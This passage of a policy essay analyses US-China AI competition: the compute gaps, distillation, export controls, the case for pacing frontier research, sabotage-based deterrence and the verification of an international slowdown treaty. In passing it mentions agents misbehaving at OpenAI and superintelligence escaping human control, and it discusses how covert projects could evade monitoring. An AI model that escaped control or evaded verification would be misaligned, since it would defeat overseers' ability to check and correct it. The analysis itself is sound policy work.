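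Test scores are a less certain measure of the gap between American and Chinese models. *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (祁, 2026) reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, a score of 47, which put it in twelfth place. But the firm had revised its tests in October to include more software engineering, scientific research and unpublished questions, and the same Kimi model had ranked fourth on the old version. 祁 suspects that the new tests revealed a gap that the old ones had missed.

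An index that combines more than 50 tests shows how quickly the gap between American and Chinese models can change. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the Washington think tank SCSP, estimates from a chart that the gap was about 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025 and 9 in November 2025. It later compares Claude Fable 5, at 163, with China's Kimi K3, at 158. The American frontier rose by about 21 points in the 17 months before Fable 5 came out. At that rate, the five-point gap is about four months of progress.

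The American advantage in compute is much larger. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) put the US share of the compute capacity it counted at 77% and China's at 12%, a ratio of more than 6 to 1. Wang says about 7 to 1, and Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* says 10 to 1. The spending gap is on a similar scale. Brookings reports that Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in one year. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) found that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

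China may also be less focused on reaching human-level AI first than American officials fear. Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers and industry care more about efficient models, wide adoption and putting AI into physical machines. If he is right, China's progress at the frontier could be slower than assumed in the table. But those priorities can change, and might do so in response to a visible American pause.

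### Parrack's case that pacing is affordable

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research group Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that people who measure the US lead in AI in months are looking at the wrong lead. He assumes that pacing AI development is good for safety and asks whether it would harm American national security. He considers measures, such as a cap on research compute, that would let companies keep selling and using AI.

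Parrack's main argument starts from an American compute advantage over China of about 9 to 1. China divides its chips among fewer large AI companies, so a leading American company has only about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart. More compute allows more experiments and more AI researchers, but research doesn't speed up in proportion. Parrack estimates that a 3.5-fold edge makes research about 1.9 times as fast when the models are equally capable. This is close to the square root of 3.5, and Gan also assumes a square-root relationship.

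An American company could therefore match its rival's research speed with a fraction of its own compute and use the rest for safety, security and customers. If both companies normally gave 64% of their compute to capability research, as in Larsen and Dean's example, the American company could cut its share to about 18% before its research became slower than the Chinese company's. Under a 15% cap, its research would run at about 90% of the Chinese company's speed, so a seven-month lead would last about six years.

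Parrack adds that even if the two countries' models became equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many copies. If China put half its compute into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much left for everything else (8.5 units against 0.5, where China's total is 1 unit). Parrack imagines the United States having several AI defenders for every AI attacker China could field.

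Pacing might not slow AI development much. OpenAI has lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, and it has notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. Parrack thinks a steadier pace could avoid some of these setbacks.

These are good reasons to think that the United States could cap research compute without losing its lead, but weaker reasons to think it could also accept a long delay, because matching China's pace slows the frontier only to that pace. In Gan's example, a company takes 18 months at full speed to get from automated coding to AI that beats top experts. At China's pace it would take 34 months, and China would start about seven months behind. American companies could therefore take up to 23 months longer than they would at full speed and still be first. That would cover the "extra year or two" that Amodei wants,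 but not a decade.

### Three ways the argument could fail

The first of three objections Parrack considers is that China could pool its compute while American companies kept theirs separate. An American company with a quarter of its country's compute would have 2.25 times as much as a single Chinese national project, so its research would be about 1.5 times as fast. But if the American company could use at most 15% of its compute for capability research while the Chinese project used 64%, the American research would run at 73% of the Chinese speed. A seven-month lead would last about two years instead of six. However, pooling would require Chinese companies to give up chips they use to serve customers, and other governments might well notice.

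Export controls could also fail while American companies are slowing down. If the national advantage fell from 9-fold to 3-fold, and the leading company's 3.5-fold advantage fell in proportion, the company would be left with an advantage of about 1.2-fold. Its research would be only 8% faster at the same share of compute, and even a mild cap would make it slower than its rival.

The third danger is that the United States loses its lead by accident. An American company that found itself three months behind could lift its cap and, with research 1.9 times as fast as its rival's, catch up in a little over three months. But it would have to find out in time, and Chinese companies can keep their best models private, just as American ones do. The rival must also not have reached the point where its AI rapidly improves itself, because nine times as many AI workers would be a poor defence against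 a much more capable system.

The capability index gives another reason to be careful with the figure of 1.9. If Chinese research had been running at half the American speed, the capability gap should have grown steadily, but the index shows that it shrank before growing again. Parrack could reply that compute matters more now that AI does some of the research. Chinese engineers have also been good at getting more out of each chip. But some of the difference probably comes from what Chinese companies learn from American ones, and slower American progress would directly affect that learning.

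### Learning from American models

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that the important thing is how large the gap would be if the United States slowed down. They divide Chinese capabilities into those that come from China's own chips, talent and data and those that come from the United States, through smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training tasks, spying, returning employees, and the help that American models give to Chinese researchers. They pay most attention to distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's answers, because it may have a large effect and is relatively easy to reduce.

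Anthropic alleges that Chinese companies distill Claude on a large scale. Its allegations, as totaled in SCSP's report, cover at least 44.8 million exchanges by four companies through about 49,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributes 28.8 million of these exchanges to Alibaba's operators. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax reportedly moved nearly half its traffic to it within a day. These are one company's accusations against its competitors, and SCSP's report cautions that test scores can't separate the effect of distillation from that of genuine Chinese engineering.

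If Chinese AI progress depends heavily on American models, the United States could slow progress worldwide by slowing its own. *America First*, a 2026 Substack essay, makes this argument but calls it speculative. It points out that people often claim both that China would overtake a slower America and that China advances by copying America, and that these claims are in tension. Lifland and colleagues also expect a US slowdown to slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal.

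If half of China's progress came from American work and an American pause cut this off at once, China's pace would halve and a seven-month American lead would allow a 14-month pause. In practice the slowdown would come late, because Chinese companies could keep learning from the American models already on sale until they had nearly caught up. Distillation also does little to help a follower overtake the leader, so one that depended on it might stall just behind. *America First* calls for measuring how much of each foreign model derives from American ones, which would show how much an American pause could slow other countries.

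A waiting period like SB 27's still lets companies sell a new model, so a foreign developer could buy access, immediately use the model for its own research and train on the answers. Only American companies would then be waiting, unless they also withheld the model from customers they couldn't identify.

Theft would be worse than distillation, because a thief who takes a model's weights gets the whole model. *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (Harjas, 2026) describes how the security start-up Hacktron broke into OpenAI in July by taking over two employees' accounts. A government's hackers could presumably do more. Harjas concludes that it makes no sense for American companies to push the frontier until they can resist such attacks, since China could steal an automated AI researcher. Parrack also lists time to improve security among the main benefits of pacing.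 A stolen model still needs chips to run on, so a country that lost its lead in capability to theft would keep its advantage in compute.

### Lengthening the lead with export controls

The United States can also slow China by selling it fewer chips. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues favour extending the American lead to gain time to manage the risks. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes the view of Anthropic and many others that if AI is dangerous enough to need a speed limit, the United States can accept one only if China slows down at the same time.

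Until November 2026, Chinese companies could get round the existing controls by renting American chips in other countries. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department agency responsible for the controls, issued a rule to stop this, effective 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that anyone supplying advanced chips to a data centre now needs a licence if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to companies with a headquarters or parent in China. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American buyers. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days to get a licence.

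"Significant" means more than 12 million units on the government's scale of chip performance, or about 760 H100s. A cluster of that size would need over four years at full speed to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, so the exemption is of little use for training a frontier model. But the threshold applies to a single data centre or a linked group, so a Chinese company might still rent smaller amounts from many unconnected ones, which would be enough for plenty of experiments.

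Rhodium Group estimates how the ratio of American to Chinese compute would change under two policies. In the first, the US government lets Chinese companies rent chips through American cloud providers. In the second, it enforces strict controls on remote access and smuggling and withdraws licences to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to China.

| US policy | Ratio in 2027 | 2030, if China struggles to make its own chips | 2030, if China succeeds |
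|---|---|---|---|
| Rented access through American companies | 7 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Strict controls | 12 to 1 | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

Strict enforcement doubles the ratio of American to Chinese compute in 2027, from 6 to 12. By the square-root relationship, having about half as much relative compute would slow Chinese companies' research to 71% of its former speed, so a seven-month lead would allow a pause of about ten months. If an American pause also halved China's progress by giving it less to copy, the pace would fall to about 35% and the pause could last 20 months. A ten-year pause achieved by restricting chips alone would require cutting China's compute almost 300-fold.

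Export controls on chips can also be evaded or legally avoided. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China, enough power for roughly a million H100s. China's recorded server imports from Taiwan are 75 times Taiwan's recorded server exports to China. Part of the mismatch arises because China records where goods were made while Taiwan records where it first shipped them, and many of the servers are legal. But servers that reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, which suggests that many contained AI chips. *No Red Flags* also notes that Chinese companies can legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

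Nvidia's Jensen Huang and others also object that tighter controls would push China to make its own chips sooner and would forfeit the influence that comes from selling to it. China already wants to be self-sufficient, so it is unclear how much faster it would go. In *Why America Wins*, the AI Futures Project predicts that China will become independent in chips in the early 2030s if enforcement stays weak and in the late 2030s if it is strong. The obstacle is largely China's lack of extreme-ultraviolet machines, which only ASML makes. Controls could therefore protect a pause of a year or two in the late 2020s quite well, but a ten-year pause would probably last longer than the controls remained effective.

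Anthropic describes two scenarios for 2028, one in which the United States has tightened controls and disrupted distillation, and one in which Chinese companies have used the loopholes to catch up. It thinks the first offers a better chance of working with China on safety. Anthropic would gain commercially from weaker Chinese competitors, which is a reason to check its argument but not to dismiss it.

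### Loss of control and misuse

How well one country can protect people on its own depends on the danger. Loss of control is most likely to begin with the most capable systems, which a handful of American companies build. An American rule that covered internal use of these systems would reach all of those companies. While they kept their lead, no other developer would have models as dangerous as the ones the rule held back, so people everywhere would be safer. Once they lost it, the danger would depend on how careful the new leaders were.

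People can misuse any sufficiently capable model, including one that a foreign company has released for anyone to download. American law can't make that company add safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. The number of such models is also growing. Pilz, Heim and Brown find that as chips and algorithms improve, more developers can train a model to any given level of performance, while the largest investors use the same improvements to stay ahead. In an older forecast, the think tank CNAS projected that the cost of reaching a given level would fall about 1,000-fold in five years. At that rate, training that costs $1 billion today would cost $1 million, which many criminal groups and almost any government could afford.

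A pause could even leave people less prepared for misuse. If a closed American model can find a new kind of software flaw seven months before any open model can, its developer can help repair vulnerable systems in the meantime. If American companies have lost their whole lead during a pause, the first model that can find the flaw may be an open one, and attackers and defenders will get it on the same day. A government could reduce this problem by slowing research on new capabilities while letting companies use their existing models for defence, as Parrack's version of pacing would.

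### Spreading rules through markets

The rules of a large market can sometimes affect what companies do elsewhere, which the law professor Anu Bradford calls the Brussels effect. A company that sells worldwide may find it cheaper to meet the strictest standard everywhere than to make a separate version for each country. The EU AI Act could spread tests and safeguards this way, because a developer that has already tested a model and added safeguards for Europe has little reason to remove the safeguards for Brazil.

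The effect is weaker for rules about research, because models that a company uses only internally never reach European customers. The EU could make access to its market depend on how a company behaves everywhere, for example by admitting only developers that keep to a research compute cap worldwide. But the company might leave. In 2024, Meta withheld some of its new models from the EU because it found regulation there unpredictable. A company that expected to build superintelligence soon might give up several years of European sales to build it first.

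Chinese developers that earn most of their money at home would lose even less by ignoring foreign rules, and a developer that gives its model away has no sales to lose. The United States and its allies have more power over companies that need their chips. They could sell advanced chips only to data centres that accepted inspectors and followed the same limits as American ones. This might work well with developers in Europe, the Gulf or India. China would be harder to influence, since the United States already refuses to sell it the best chips and so has less left to withhold.

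Amodei's September plan includes a step between national rules and a global agreement, in which companies in democratic countries would adopt common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. The main chipmaking suppliers are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so a small group of friendly governments could apply such limits to most of the world's advanced chips. The group would still need China to slow down for any delay much longer than its lead over China.

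### When development moves elsewhere

Strict rules can drive away the companies they are meant to restrain, and the smaller the territory the rules cover, the more easily a company can leave. A developer facing a Californian cap might shift some of its work to Texas within months, unless the law applied to everything the company did. Leaving the country is much harder. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that almost three quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025, and that American projects also go up faster than most others. But it calls this lead fragile, because electricity, permits and political opposition increasingly limit construction. The Institute for Progress wants Congress to make sure companies can keep building data centres in America.

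Export controls would also make it harder for companies to move abroad, since a data centre in another country may need a licence for its chips. But the November rule exempts American buyers in the five added countries. That is sensible as a measure against Chinese access, but it would make it easier for an American company to escape a domestic cap by building in Malaysia. Lawmakers could close this gap by applying the cap to all of a company's compute, wherever it is. They would find it harder to stop researchers from resigning and joining a foreign company, or investors from backing one.

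Relocation matters most if the developers who take over are less careful. Suppose the leading company would create a 20% risk of catastrophe at full speed and 12% if it slowed down, but a less careful rival would create a 40% risk if it took the lead. If slowing down gave the rival a 50% chance of overtaking, the overall risk would rise from 20% to 26%. Slowing down would reduce the risk only if the chance of being overtaken was below about 29%.

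The compute figures suggest that this chance is fairly low for a delay of a few months, though people who oppose domestic rules often assume it is high. It rises as the delay uses up the lead. Foreign developers are also not necessarily less careful than American ones, since the worst known incidents of 2026 happened inside American companies.

Lifland would start with a pause anyway, partly to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have American companies resume work "as slowly as possible without losing to China" while the government tried to slow China down. This plan limits the risk that China overtakes the United States, but it makes the time the world gets depend on how fast China moves.

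### Deterrence

A country could also try to hold its rivals back by threatening to sabotage their AI projects. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, set out this idea in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that built superintelligence could dominate the others if it alone controlled the system, or destroy them if it lost control. Its rivals would therefore have strong reasons to stop it, and each state would hold back because it expected the others to sabotage its attempt.

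The sabotage could begin with spying, then move to hidden interference such as corrupting a training run. If that failed, a state could launch cyberattacks on a data centre's power or cooling and, as a last resort, bomb the building. The threat is believable because data centres are large, fragile and hard to hide, and it doesn't require any government to trust another's promises. Successful sabotage could almost stop a rival's progress at the frontier, allowing the very long delays that export controls can't provide.

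A government that threatens to attack a rival's AI project has to know when to carry out the threat. A nuclear test is easy to detect, but a data centre where AI has begun to improve itself may look from outside like one serving customers. If the rival's progress were ten times as fast as usual, officials could have only weeks to notice, agree and act. Attacking too early would destroy something harmless. If they waited too long, the rival might already have copied the model elsewhere, and the attack would achieve nothing. Fear of attack would also encourage countries to spread their chips out, bury them and hide what they were doing.

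The threat could itself cause a catastrophe. If the United States or China bombed one of the other's data centres, the victim would have nuclear weapons and might not believe the attack was limited. Even covert sabotage could escalate if each side misjudged what the other would tolerate. Combining deterrence with a unilateral pause would also be awkward, because the pausing country would be threatening to attack a rival for research that its own companies had been doing a few months earlier.

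Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest ways to make the arrangement more stable. Governments could explain in advance which projects they would attack and how, build large data centres far from cities, and let rivals see enough of their work to know that it was not a bid for superintelligence. Those measures would reduce the danger of a mistaken attack, but the two sides would have to agree on the limits and find a way to check that each kept to them.

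## What an international agreement needs and how to check it

An agreement between the United States and China could delay superintelligence for much longer than either country's lead would last, but each government would have to believe that the other was complying. When an interviewer asked Vice President JD Vance whether the US would consider a pause if the risks became intolerable, he said he didn't know, because China might carry on. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* uses his answer to illustrate the "assurance dilemma," in which neither rival can be sure that the other will comply with a deal, even if the deal would benefit both.

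### When restraint is stable

In this invented example, the United States and China each choose whether to restrain their AI development or race, and each rates the possible results from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). The first number in each cell is the American rating and the second is the Chinese one.

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US restrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| US races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

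If China holds back, the US gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the US gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. Racing is better either way, and China faces the same choice, so both race and get 2, even though each would get 3 if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. An essay published by Lawfare describes stakes of this kind, in which the winner might gain unassailable military dominance and the loser might face annihilation in a war.

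The rating of 4 for winning depends on the winner being able to control what it builds. If leaders thought that a superintelligence built in a hurry would probably escape human control, they might rate mutual restraint at 4 and winning at only 3. Each country would then do best to hold back if the other did, and would choose to do so if it thought the other was more than 50% likely to hold back. Convincing leaders of the danger therefore helps a lot, but they would still want to check that the other country was holding back.

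Verification can make restraint stable even in the original table. Suppose inspectors catch a cheat with probability *d* before it gains an advantage, and the other country then races too, leaving both with 2. Cheating is worth 4 − 2*d* on average, which is less than 3 if *d* is above 50%. In general, cheating doesn't pay if

d > (W − R) / (W − C)

where W is the value of winning, R the value of mutual restraint, and C what a cheat is left with after getting caught. If winning is worth 10 instead of 4, inspectors need to catch seven cheats out of eight. Penalties can make up for some missed cheating. If a cheat also lost its data centres and ended up with 0, catching 70% would be enough.

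Even with perfect inspections, both countries racing remains a stable outcome, because neither wants to stop alone. They would have to start together.

### Who has to join first

The United States and China held 89% of the compute that RAND counted in 2025, so no agreement can do much without them. Scher and colleagues think that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They expect the next developer to catch up in perhaps a couple of years if both countries paused but nobody enforced the limits elsewhere.

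Countries that make chips and chipmaking equipment would have to join soon afterwards. The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan could refuse to supply a country that stayed outside, and their companies' records would show where new chips had gone. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, controlling the supply would be easy because only a few companies, such as Nvidia and Huawei, can design AI chips. China would also have to open its chip factories to inspection, since it is trying to replace American chips with its own.

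Countries that only host data centres have less power to refuse. A host that rejected inspections could not replace its chips as they wore out, so it would gradually lose its computing power. Scher and colleagues would also offer these countries security and access to AI infrastructure, and impose sanctions if that failed.

The writer Dave Friedman thinks this underestimates the smaller countries. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, he expects them to bargain over security guarantees, exemptions and a share of the profits. Taiwan is the hardest case, because its government would have good reason to ask what else the US had offered China.

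### Slowing down or stopping

The two most detailed designs are the AI Futures Project's Plan A, published in July 2026, and MIRI's draft treaty. Plan A would slow progress towards superintelligence, while MIRI's treaty would stop it.

In Plan A's scenario, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029. All countries declare their chips and stop training new models, but companies can keep serving customers with their existing models. After long negotiations, training resumes under what the AI Futures Project calls "total research transparency". Companies have to publish their AI research and let outsiders study their models, although they keep the weights of their best models private. Dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leading ones, so no single company has a secret lead to protect.

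In their summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, Rodriguez and Cox describe an arrangement with no global regulator. Each country would regulate its own companies, and the others would check what those companies were doing. If American officials saw a Chinese experiment that worried them, they could raise it with Beijing before anyone built a product from it.

The plan also tries to deter cheating by keeping new data centres easy to destroy. The US would build its new data centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, so each country could destroy the other's without attacking its homeland. Each might also control switches that remotely disable the other's chips, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. If the deal collapsed, both countries would lose most of the computing power they had built under it.

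MIRI's treaty would put an executive council in charge, with the US and China as its only initial members. Scher and colleagues want to keep the council small so that it can change the rules quickly. A technical body would run the inspections, but American and Chinese intelligence agencies would also do their own checks.

| | Plan A | MIRI's treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | About ten years, with superintelligence in 2040 instead of 2030 | Potentially decades, until researchers can make superintelligence safe |
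| Who decides | Each country, after bargaining with the others | The executive council |
| Enforcement | Open research, monitored data centres and the threat of losing compute | Monitored chips, sanctions, visa bans and, if necessary, disruption of illegal projects |
| If a country leaves | Both sides' new compute is destroyed | It would presumably face the same sanctions and disruption as a country that never joined |
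| Main ways to fail | A dangerous model passes the safeguards, or the deal ends and the compute survives | Political support runs out, or a hidden project succeeds |

The AI Futures Project prefers to keep AI improving because it doubts that a complete halt would last. It thinks even a well-run halt could plausibly collapse within about ten years, leaving the world racing again with little gained from the delay. But its own plan may not last much longer. Friedman reports that the project's analysis puts the chance of the deal collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years at about 48%. If that rate of failure stayed constant, a treaty meant to last decades would have only a 14% chance of working for 30 years.

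A collapse could do more harm under Plan A. Tom Davidson, an AI researcher, objects that the plan piles up "dry tinder", meaning chips that companies could quickly turn to capability research if the rules broke down. The scenario starts 2029 with the equivalent of about 200 million H100 chips, and its privacy rules provide for as many as 100 billion. By Gan's square-root relationship, 500 times as many chips would make research about 22 times as fast, although nobody has tested it over anything like that range. *Plan A*, a list of suggestions for further work on the scenario, mentions a possible version that limits the number of chips instead. That version would also be easier to enforce, but it would leave the world with less computing power for medicine, business and safety research.

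### Counting chips

Inspectors first need to know how many chips exist and where they are. They could track each new chip from the factory to a declared data centre. According to the United Nations advisory brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), officials can verify, now or soon, how much compute a site has and roughly where it is.

Chips already sold are harder to find. Scher and colleagues would combine sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity data, tips from employees and intelligence work. Some owners would have reasons not to report their chips. Companies in China that use smuggled chips, for example, might not want to explain how they got them.

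Future chips could help by proving where they are. Each chip would use a secret digital key to sign replies to trusted computers at known locations. The delay before each reply would show roughly how far away the chip was. Engineers would need to protect the key well enough that a government couldn't extract it from a chip it possessed. Companies replace AI chips every few years, so a new feature could reach most of the world's AI chips in about that time.

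According to Rodriguez and Cox, about 99% of the compute that matters for AI is in large data centres that countries could declare. That is encouraging, but it doesn't mean there is a 99% chance of catching cheating. The remaining 1% of the scenario's 200 million H100-equivalents is 2 million, more than enough for a dangerous project if somebody could gather the chips in one place.

### Inspecting the sites

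Inspectors would then visit the declared data centres, compare the equipment with the declaration and question the staff. Such inspections need little new technology, and governments already carry them out at nuclear power stations and banks. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that resident inspectors would make unapproved training extremely hard to hide.

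The comparison works best for a large training run, which may occupy thousands of chips for months. It works less well for a small experiment on a better algorithm, which looks much like ordinary work. Inspectors also have to confirm, without taking apart equipment worth billions of dollars, that a server's contents match its label and that it has no undeclared connection to another building.

Friedman notes that the AI Futures Project's assessment lists physical inspection among the areas where work has not started or is behind schedule. Inspections could begin within months of a deal if both governments wanted them, but inspections that a hostile, well-funded state could not fool would take longer to develop.

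### Confirming what the chips are doing

A data centre that trains a forbidden model can look much like one that answers customers' questions. Engineers are developing a way to tell them apart that doesn't require the owner to hand over its secrets:

1. A device called a network tap copies the data passing between servers and records a digital fingerprint of it. The company can't change the data later without changing the fingerprint.
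2. Inspectors pick some of the records at random.
3. The company supplies the full data for those records to a sealed computer with no outside connection.
4. That computer repeats the calculation using the model the company declared. If the result doesn't match, the chips were doing something else.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a similar system. The sealed computer reports whether the records passed, and the inspectors never see the model or the customers' messages.

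Random checks can catch cheating cheaply. If a fraction *f* of the records is false and inspectors test *n* of them, the chance that they find at least one is

1 − (1 − f)^n

If a company used 1% of its compute for forbidden work, 300 checks would have a 95% chance of exposing it. If it used 0.1%, inspectors would need about 3,000 checks for the same chance. These figures assume that the taps capture everything and that the test never misclassifies forbidden work as permitted. Engineers have not yet shown that either assumption holds against a determined state.

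Chips that both countries trust would be very hard to make, but *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* (2026) argues that each side could instead use checking equipment that it built itself. The same post warns that verifying simple totals, such as how much compute goes to training, isn't enough, because a country could report the right total and still train the wrong model. Inspectors could check these totals sooner than anything else, so an early agreement might have to rely on rather weak evidence.

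The verification hardware exists only in pilot projects. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the engineering firm Amodo, describes the firm's own trial of taps and repeated calculations on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a start-up, is testing similar methods on H100 servers while a government-funded team tries to defeat them, and it publishes both failures and successes. Amodo has a commercial interest in the field, but both tests use the kind of equipment that an agreement would cover.

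In Plan A's scenario, going from a rack to the world's data centres takes about three years. The first equipment would cost less than $10 billion, according to Rodriguez and Cox, and monitoring would add 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data centre, or $10 million to $100 million for a $10 billion site. That is a small cost for companies that spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year, so the main obstacle is time. Friedman lists accurate reporting, large-scale monitoring and preventing leaks through the inspection equipment as other areas where the work is late.

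Several imperfect verification methods used together may catch more violations than one good method. Researchers have identified six largely independent approaches, including security features inside chips and separate monitoring devices attached to them. If each approach missed half of all violations and their failures were unrelated, all six together would miss less than 2%. In practice, the share missed could be higher, because one method of evasion might defeat several approaches at once. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) argues that investing in research now would make a later agreement cheaper and less of a security risk.

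### Finding undeclared projects

Sampling at declared sites cannot reveal a secret one. Intelligence agencies could look for unexplained electricity use, missing chips or AI researchers who stop publishing. Tracking chips is probably more promising than searching for buildings, because a country could spread a project across several ordinary-looking sites.

Staff may also reveal a secret project. Suppose a project has 500 staff, and each has a 0.5% chance of telling a foreign government about it in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody tells is about 8% in the first year and less than 0.1% over three years. But people in a police state do not decide independently. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then ran a secret programme with tens of thousands of workers. Western governments confirmed its scale only after a senior scientist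 defected in 1989.

The AI Futures Project relies less on finding a secret project than on keeping it too small to win. In one version of its scenario, a covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while the declared projects use about 100 million for AI research. A leading company with a quarter of that 100 million would have 50 times as much compute as the covert project. Under the square-root relationship between compute and research speed, the covert project would do research at about 14% of the company's speed. It would need almost 11 years to make the progress the company could make in 18 months.

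That is about as long as Plan A is meant to last, and by then the open companies would have much better models. Under a halt, nobody else would be moving ahead, so even a slow secret project would eventually have the best AI. The AI Futures Project sees this as a main weakness of a long halt. MIRI's much stricter chip limits partly address this, since a country that had to declare every cluster of more than 16 H100s would have trouble gathering 500,000. If it succeeded, it could train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP in less than three days at full speed.

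Plan A has the opposite problem, because anyone cheating on the agreement can use the research that companies publish. The AI Futures Project would reduce this danger by having AI progress come more from additional chips, which a secret project can't copy, and less from new algorithms. This is also one reason the plan accumulates so much dry tinder.

### A test from the Cold War

In the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, American and Soviet scientists each measured a nuclear explosion at the other country's test site. The two governments had signed a treaty in 1974 limiting underground tests to 150 kilotons, but it had not entered into force, partly because the United States doubted that it could measure Soviet explosions accurately enough. The visiting scientists lowered a cable into a hole near the bomb and timed how quickly the shock wave crushed the cable. They compared the result with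 readings from distant earthquake sensors. The treaty entered into force in 1990.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) cites the experiment as one that helped advance arms control. American and Chinese engineers could similarly try to defeat each other's network taps on a rack of ordinary servers. Neither government would have to accept any limits first, and both would learn whether their methods worked.

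But AI is harder to check. Training runs don't shake the ground thousands of miles away, as nuclear explosions do. A limit on compute would also keep getting weaker as algorithms improved, whereas the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests meant the same thing in 1990 as in 1974. And private companies own most AI chips, which much of the economy may soon depend on, while the US and Soviet governments owned their bombs, which had no commercial use.

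### Why a government might leave anyway

Friedman's main criticism of Plan A is that monitoring can show whether a country has broken the rules but can't give it a reason to keep them. The payoff table shows the same problem. Suppose American leaders became so confident of winning an open race that they rated the race at 3.5 instead of 2, while still rating the deal at 3. The formula would then require inspectors to catch 200% of cheats. No inspections could help, because the US would prefer to leave the deal openly.

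The two countries would also struggle to agree on what each should get. Plan A gives China access to American methods and time for its companies to catch up. Friedman thinks Washington would find the plan unacceptable for this reason, while Beijing would see a deal that preserved a large American lead as containment. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) shows how strong the American objection could be. The company considers it essential for the US and its allies to stay ahead, because an authoritarian government could use powerful AI to repress people on an unprecedented scale.

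Astral Codex Ten argues that China would benefit from an enforced tie because it is losing the race. A critic of the AI Futures Project's plan doubts that Chinese leaders see it that way, since China leads the world in batteries, industrial robots, electricity generation and many other technologies, and may not think that trailing by eight months in AI threatens its future. One of the plan's co-authors concedes that China would have less reason to sign if it caught up, but says the US would then have more. A deal might be easiest when neither government is confident of winning.

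Friedman also thinks Plan A relies on each country having the other's strengths. An American president would need to direct private companies as quickly as Beijing can, but Congress, the courts and the states could obstruct this, and a formal treaty would need the Senate's consent. China would need to be as open to outside auditors as an American company is.

The same critic says half the deal is missing because Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes. In the scenario, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to keep learning on the job. Chinese regulators think it is fine, American regulators want to ban it, and the two presidents bargain and threaten until Xi Jinping agrees to a mutual ban. The critic asks why a country would let a rival destroy much of its economy without knowing how the two would settle disputes before it came to that. The co-author replies that the group considered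 adding more structure and would welcome a better idea, but thinks even this version would be safer than the present race.

Destructible data centres could make a dispute more dangerous. As with threats of sabotage, countries would find it hard to know when to act, because experts might disagree about whether a model had become dangerous and there is no equivalent of radar to settle the question. Friedman worries that each country might strike early to avoid losing its chance, or destroy its own data centres during a false alarm. A country that depended less on AI than its rival might gain from destroying both sides' compute. MIRI's treaty avoids the arrangement with Mongolia and Canada, but its provision for disrupting illegal projects could also lead to conflict.

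### Spying and concentrated power

Inspectors who can enter a data centre can also learn how it works, whom it serves and how to attack it. Scher and colleagues accept that their inspections could leak sensitive information. Sealed computers and digital fingerprints would reduce this risk, and Plan A makes algorithms public anyway, leaving fewer secrets to steal. But countries would still want to protect model weights, customers' messages and military work.

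The two countries will probably accept fewer inspections of military AI than of any other AI. Harack expects severe political resistance to detailed checks on mobile AI devices such as weapons. An agreement could exclude drones and still cover the data centres that train frontier models, but letting either country exempt a data centre by calling it military would leave a large gap.

The checks could also give governments too much power over their own citizens. Under Plan A, officials would have physical access to most of what passes through AI systems. The critic notes that the plan would guarantee full privacy on at most 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide, while 100 billion could run without that guarantee. If people used AI to run businesses, write software and plan election campaigns, a government that could read their requests could see almost everything they did. People could not avoid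 this by running a new advanced model at home, because the plan would ban companies from publishing the weights.

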